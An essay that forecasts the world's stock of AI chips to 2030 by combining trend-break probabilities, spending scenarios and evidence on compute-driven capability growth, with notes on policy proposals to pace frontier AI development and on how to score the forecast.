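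The DeepSeek episode rules out the simplest version of the substitution argument, that a large gain in efficiency must quickly reduce orders. But capex might have risen just as much without DeepSeek, because hyperscalers had planned much of their 2025 spending before January, and the reasoning models that spread that year use far more computing per answer than earlier ones.

The 2026 record is similar. OpenAI made its models cheaper to run and cut prices, and customers used about 14 times as many tokens from Luna. In the months when OpenAI's loss was falling fastest, the rent on CoreWeave's older chips rose by 30 to 50%. If better methods were reducing the need for computing, those chips should have been the first to lose value. But a shortage can hide substitution, because waiting buyers will take any chips that others release. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn may be an early sign of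 substitution.

Methods were already improving severalfold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold, so the recent trend in purchases already reflects rapid efficiency gains. Continued improvement at the same rate is therefore not enough reason to forecast a slowdown, but a sudden jump could be. If a new method let developers serve today's customers with a tenth of the chips, and use then tripled every year, it would take about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) for customers to need all the chips again. Developers could use some of the idle chips for research and training in the meantime, as long as their investors were willing to pay for computing that no customer had yet asked for.

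## Combining continuation, slowdown and substitution in one forecast

Weak demand, scarce finance and better methods could each slow purchases of chips. A single forecast has to include all three without counting the same evidence twice. A convenient starting point is the chance that a trend this old will break for any reason.

### The starting chance of a trend break

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. After S occurrences in T trials, the chance of another in the next trial is:

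(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

The AI chip boom has run for about four years without a break. If each year is a trial, the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance of a break in 2027. For longer periods, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of no break, adding one more uneventful year to the record each time. The chance of no break in the four years to the end of 2030 is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9, or 56%.

The same calculation in months gives 51%, although the evidence is identical. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, trace the problem to the rule's starting assumption. Before any evidence comes in, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an event in the first trial at 50%, whether a trial lasts a month or a decade. They instead treat events as arriving at an unknown average rate, and choose a starting belief about that rate that stays the same in any unit of time. Their formula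 is:

chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

If the forecaster chose to start the record at an event, that event adds no new information and is not counted in S. The chip boom began with a break in early 2023, so S is 0 and the chance of no further break by the end of 2030 is (1 + 4/4)⁻¹, or 50%. Gott's argument, which uses only the age of a trend, gives the same answer, 4 ÷ (4 + 4). The two formulas always agree when S is 0.

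A longer record changes the result only slightly. AI computing took off in 2012, fell below OpenAI's steep trend by 2020 and surged in 2023. Two breaks in the 14 years after the 2012 one give a chance of (1 + 4/14)⁻³, or 47%, that there will be no break in the next four years. This is a rough check because the breaks come from different series.

When there are few past events, a small change in the formula can noticeably change the forecast. In a worked example, Sevilla and Erdil get a 38% chance that Chile has no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more for 7.5 years, after three in the previous 12 years. But the formula they finally recommend adds one imaginary event and would give 23%.

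The main objection to all three methods is that they leave out known causes. Laplace estimated the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow from 5,000 years of sunrises, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that anyone who knows how the sun works has much better evidence than the count. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when a forecaster has only a short record but good reason to expect a long wait. For chips, the known causes mostly suggest that the trend is more likely to end than its age implies, because continuing it takes trillions of dollars.

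### Adjusting without counting twice

The starting chance can be updated in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if growth continues ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

As before, growth counts as continuing if the capacity sold each year at least doubles on average, here from 2026 to 2030. A trend can also break upwards, but at this level of spending the example treats every break as a slowdown, which makes the starting odds 1 to 1. The ratios below are illustrative judgments.

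| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 1.2 | A shortage in 2026 is good evidence about 2027 but weak evidence about 2030 |
| Finance | 0.5 | Capex has overtaken cash flow, and four more years at this pace would need trillions in outside money |
| Substitutes | 0.9 | The trend already includes fast efficiency gains, so only the risk of a sudden jump counts |

Multiplied together, they give odds of 0.54, or a 35% chance that growth continues.

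Rising rents, full data centres and long backlogs are all effects of one shortage, so they share one ratio. A forecaster who gave each a separate ratio of 1.2 would put the chance at 44%. Negative free cash flow, record default-insurance prices and falling share prices are largely one fact about finance, and treating them as three would cause a larger error, cutting the chance to 12%. OpenAI's flat autumn revenue could be a sign of weak demand or of substitution, and a forecaster should count it under only one of them.

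The ratios also have to be conditional on each other. If demand collapses, finance will probably become scarce too, so the finance ratio should reflect only how likely lenders are to stop lending while customers still want more computing.

### The world's AI chips in 2030

The example starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and, as before, adds 33 million in 2026 to reach 53 million. It also assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much capacity every year, the middle of the 1.3 to 1.5 range. The paths differ only in what buyers spend:

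- **Spending keeps growing.** Spending on chips rises 60% a year through 2030, TrendForce's forecast rate for capex in 2027.
- **Spending levels off.** It rises 40% in 2027, close to the analysts' consensus for the four largest companies, and then stays flat.
- **Spending falls.** It rises 40% in 2027, halves in 2028 and stays there.

| End of year | Keeps growing (million H100e) | Levels off | Falls |
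|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 127 | 118 | 118 |
| 2028 | 293 | 208 | 163 |
| 2029 | 663 | 335 | 226 |
| 2030 | 1,494 | 513 | 315 |
| Illustrative weight | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The paths hardly differ at the end of 2027, so a forecaster won't learn much from the stock itself for at least a year. Even on the falling path, the stock multiplies by six in the four years after 2026. (The middle path ends well above the 318 million of the earlier flat-spending example because spending rises for one more year and chips improve slightly faster.)

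The 35% weight comes from the odds calculation. The middle path covers everything between continued doubling and a fall, including slower growth. It gets more than twice the weight of the falling path because a shortage of finance alone would probably slow spending without halving it.

Each path also has its own uncertainty, since Epoch AI's estimates of past sales are rough and price-performance may not improve by exactly 1.4. Suppose the true stock lies within a factor of 1.6 of a path's figure 80% of the time. The chance that the stock in 2030 is below any number x is then:

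sum over the paths of weight × Φ(ln(x ÷ path's figure) ÷ 0.37)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.37 is the standard deviation, in natural logarithms, that corresponds to a factor of 1.6. The median is the x at which the sum reaches 50%.

| Weights (growing / level / falling) | Median (million H100e) | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 35 / 45 / 20 | 610 | 280–1,840 |
| 50 / 35 / 15 | 850 | 310–2,030 |
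| 20 / 45 / 35 | 480 | 250–1,500 |

With the first set of weights, the world's stock grows about thirtyfold in the five years from the end of 2025. If annual sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach 2.1 billion H100e, but the forecast gives that only about a 6% chance.

Moving 15 percentage points onto or off the growing path shifts the median by roughly 20 to 40%. Price-performance matters about as much. The median is 500 million H100e if price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and 730 million if it improves by a factor of 1.5. Retirements matter less, because scrapping every chip made before 2027 would lower the median by less than a tenth.

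Simply averaging the three paths would give a high figure, about 820 million H100e, because the growing path is much larger than the others. The median is safer to quote, but it falls between two paths and describes neither very well, so looking at the paths separately is more useful when planning for 2030.

### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns a forecast of compute into a forecast of what AI can do. It measures ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

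Their model has two parts. Ability depends on effective training compute, which is the compute C spent on training multiplied by the quality A of the methods:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. With E for the compute spent on experiments:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, everything grows in proportion:

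growth in time horizon = c × growth in research compute

These growth rates are measured in logarithms, so if compute slowed from quadrupling each year to doubling, its growth rate would halve. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The proportional rule holds only if F is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. On that slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit flattened a little at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

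One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, the forecast date for an AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date is seven years later than the trend suggests.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because they need more doublings after the slowdown starts. If each of those doublings takes seven extra months, a milestone that needs two of them arrives 14 months late, and one that needs six arrives three and a half years late. The horizon at 80% reliability is always shorter than at 50%, so when growth slows it has more doublings left to reach the same task length. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer still, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

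In OpenAI's data, research compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, which makes the model easy to apply to the chip forecast. If a developer's research compute grows only as fast as the world's stock from the end of 2026 to 2030, its time horizon would double about every 10 months on the growing path, 15 on the level path and 19 on the falling path. A developer whose share of that stock is still rising could double its time horizon faster for a few years.

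### Does progress in methods depend on compute?

The model's weakest assumption is that experiments are limited by compute and never by researchers. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. When they added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

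AI now does part of that research. If it quadrupled effective research labour each year, the same calculation would give a slowdown of only about a third. But AI labour also runs on chips, so a compute slowdown would reduce it too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up research. AP (2026) reported that the evaluators found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes much of it as open to several interpretations. Anthropic's computing capacity also grew several-fold during 2025, so a speedup doesn't by itself show that research no longer depends on chips.

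In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the second jump, the fastest developer should have sped up twice and now be improving four times as fast as before. Each company instead seems to have sped up once, which suggests that Anthropic was late to make the same change in training. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a speedup from AI research assistants.

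Either way, the steady growth that the model started from has ended. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested each on later data. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, the best description was a separate trend for reasoning models, rising two to three times as fast as the older trend. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

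Reasoning models use more compute in reinforcement learning and in answering, but the model's definition of research compute excludes compute used in answering. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 gained even more from this extra compute than o1 did, scoring 149 against GPT-4o's 127 at roughly the same pretraining loss. Developers had found a new way to turn compute into ability, and a forecast based on past uses of compute would have missed it.

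The small size of Anthropic's training runs is harder to reconcile with the model. If λ/β is 0.95, as the researchers estimate, a developer whose experiments grew as before but whose training runs stayed the same size should improve about half as fast (0.95 ÷ 1.95) as one that expanded both. Most of 2026's Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that 机器之心 reported, yet Anthropic's progress sped up. This is only suggestive, because Anthropic hasn't published how its runs grew from year to year.

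Some evidence still suggests that methods and compute are closely linked, since some methods work best at scale and a developer without large training runs would not get their full benefit. Davidson thinks this effect is real but probably too small to prevent a software-driven acceleration, and wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is weak evidence for either view, because Cotra and Denain could not separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods.

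A sensible forecaster would therefore accept the 2025 finding that slower growth in compute slows the growth of the time horizon, but would assume a smaller effect. Halving the growth of compute might slow the growth of the time horizon by a third to a half. The 2033 date is better treated as one scenario than as a central estimate. The forecast should also include a separate probability that AI research stops needing more chips, since the model cannot represent that case.

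### Slowdowns chosen by policy

Governments or developers could also slow AI development deliberately while customers and lenders still want more. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is built.

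In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of frontier development. He opposes a complete stop. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

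These steps are small so far. If a company built a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different limit, under which developers would agree not to push pretraining loss below a set level until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a cap on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

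*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI causes a runaway acceleration of AI research.

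A cap of this kind would slow the growth of AI's abilities without removing any chips, so it belongs first in the forecast of abilities. It could still reduce later chip purchases. Raising the share of computing that serves customers from 19% to 51% would give a developer 2.7 times as much capacity for users, enough for about 11 months of growth if use tripled every year. The cap would also weaken the main reason to buy research chips, which is to stay ahead of rivals.

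The three spending paths leave out policy. The cleanest way to add it is to estimate the chance of a binding limit by a given date, make a second forecast that assumes the limit, and weight the two forecasts by that chance. This also prevents the common mistake of treating a deliberate pause as a sign that customers need no more computing, for example if Anthropic uses less compute for pretraining this winter because it chose to wait.

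### Indicators to watch

The thresholds below are judgments, chosen so that ordinary variation won't often cross them.

| Indicator | Supports continued growth | Supports levelling off or a fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity sold over four quarters | At least doubles | Rises less than 1.5 times |
| Hyperscalers' capex plans for 2027 and 2028 | Rise 50% or more, after allowing for memory prices | Show little growth, or companies cut them during the year |
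| Rent for a given older chip | Holds steady or rises | Falls more than 30% in a year while chips stand idle |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue | Grows at least as fast as their computing costs | Grows more slowly than those costs for three quarters |
| Hyperscalers' free cash flow | Recovers while capex keeps rising | Stays negative while borrowing gets more expensive |
| Compute needed per unit of AI | Falls at its usual rate | Falls about tenfold within months, and orders drop |

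Capacity sold deserves the most weight because it is closest to the quantity being forecast. Capex plans and developers' revenue give earlier but less direct warnings. A single indicator crossing its threshold for one quarter shouldn't move the forecast much.

Suppose capacity sold in 2027 is only 1.4 times that of 2026, and a forecaster thinks such a result is four times as likely if growth won't continue as if it will. The odds of continued growth then fall from 0.54 to 0.13, or a 12% chance. If the result is equally likely under levelling off and under a fall, the probabilities of those two paths keep the same ratio and rise to 61% and 27%.

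Audited figures on how developers divide their compute would be the most useful for policy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this breakdown, along with how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee AI agents. A fall in the share of compute used for research while total compute rose would point to deliberate pacing. If the total also stopped growing, finance or demand would be a likelier cause.

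### Scoring the forecast

A forecast's author should write down in advance how it will be scored. This one could be scored against Epoch AI's estimate, as published on 1 July 2031, of all AI chip capacity sold by the end of 2030. The publication date matters because Epoch AI revises its past estimates. The author should also name a fallback source and a method for converting new chips to H100e.

The paths also need definite boundaries. Growth counts as continuing if the capacity sold in 2030 is at least 16 times the amount sold in 2026 (four doublings). Spending counts as falling if buyers spend at least 30% less on chips in 2030 than in 2027, after inflation. Any other outcome counts as levelling off.

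A scorer can then grade the weights with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities. The scorer subtracts each path's outcome (1 for the path that happened and 0 for the others) from its forecast probability, squares the three differences, and adds them up, so a lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| What happens | Score for 35 / 45 / 20 | Score for equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
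| Growth continues | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spending levels off | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Spending falls | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Spending therefore has to level off for these weights to score better than those of a forecaster who claims to know nothing, because they lean towards that outcome. One result can't show whether the probabilities were reasonable. Scores for each year from 2027 would help, although a single boom or slump would affect several of them.

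The median needs a separate test, preferably using the ratio between forecast and outcome. If the stock turned out to be 900 million H100e, the median forecast of 610 million would be too low by a factor of 1.5, while an extension of the 2.5-fold trend would be too high by a factor of 2.4. If this method can't beat simple extrapolation over several years, it isn't worth the extra work.

The scorer should also compare spending and price-performance with what the forecast assumed. Lower spending and better chips than expected could offset each other and leave the total almost exactly right, much as offsetting errors made the 1963 forecast of American energy use in 1980 accurate.
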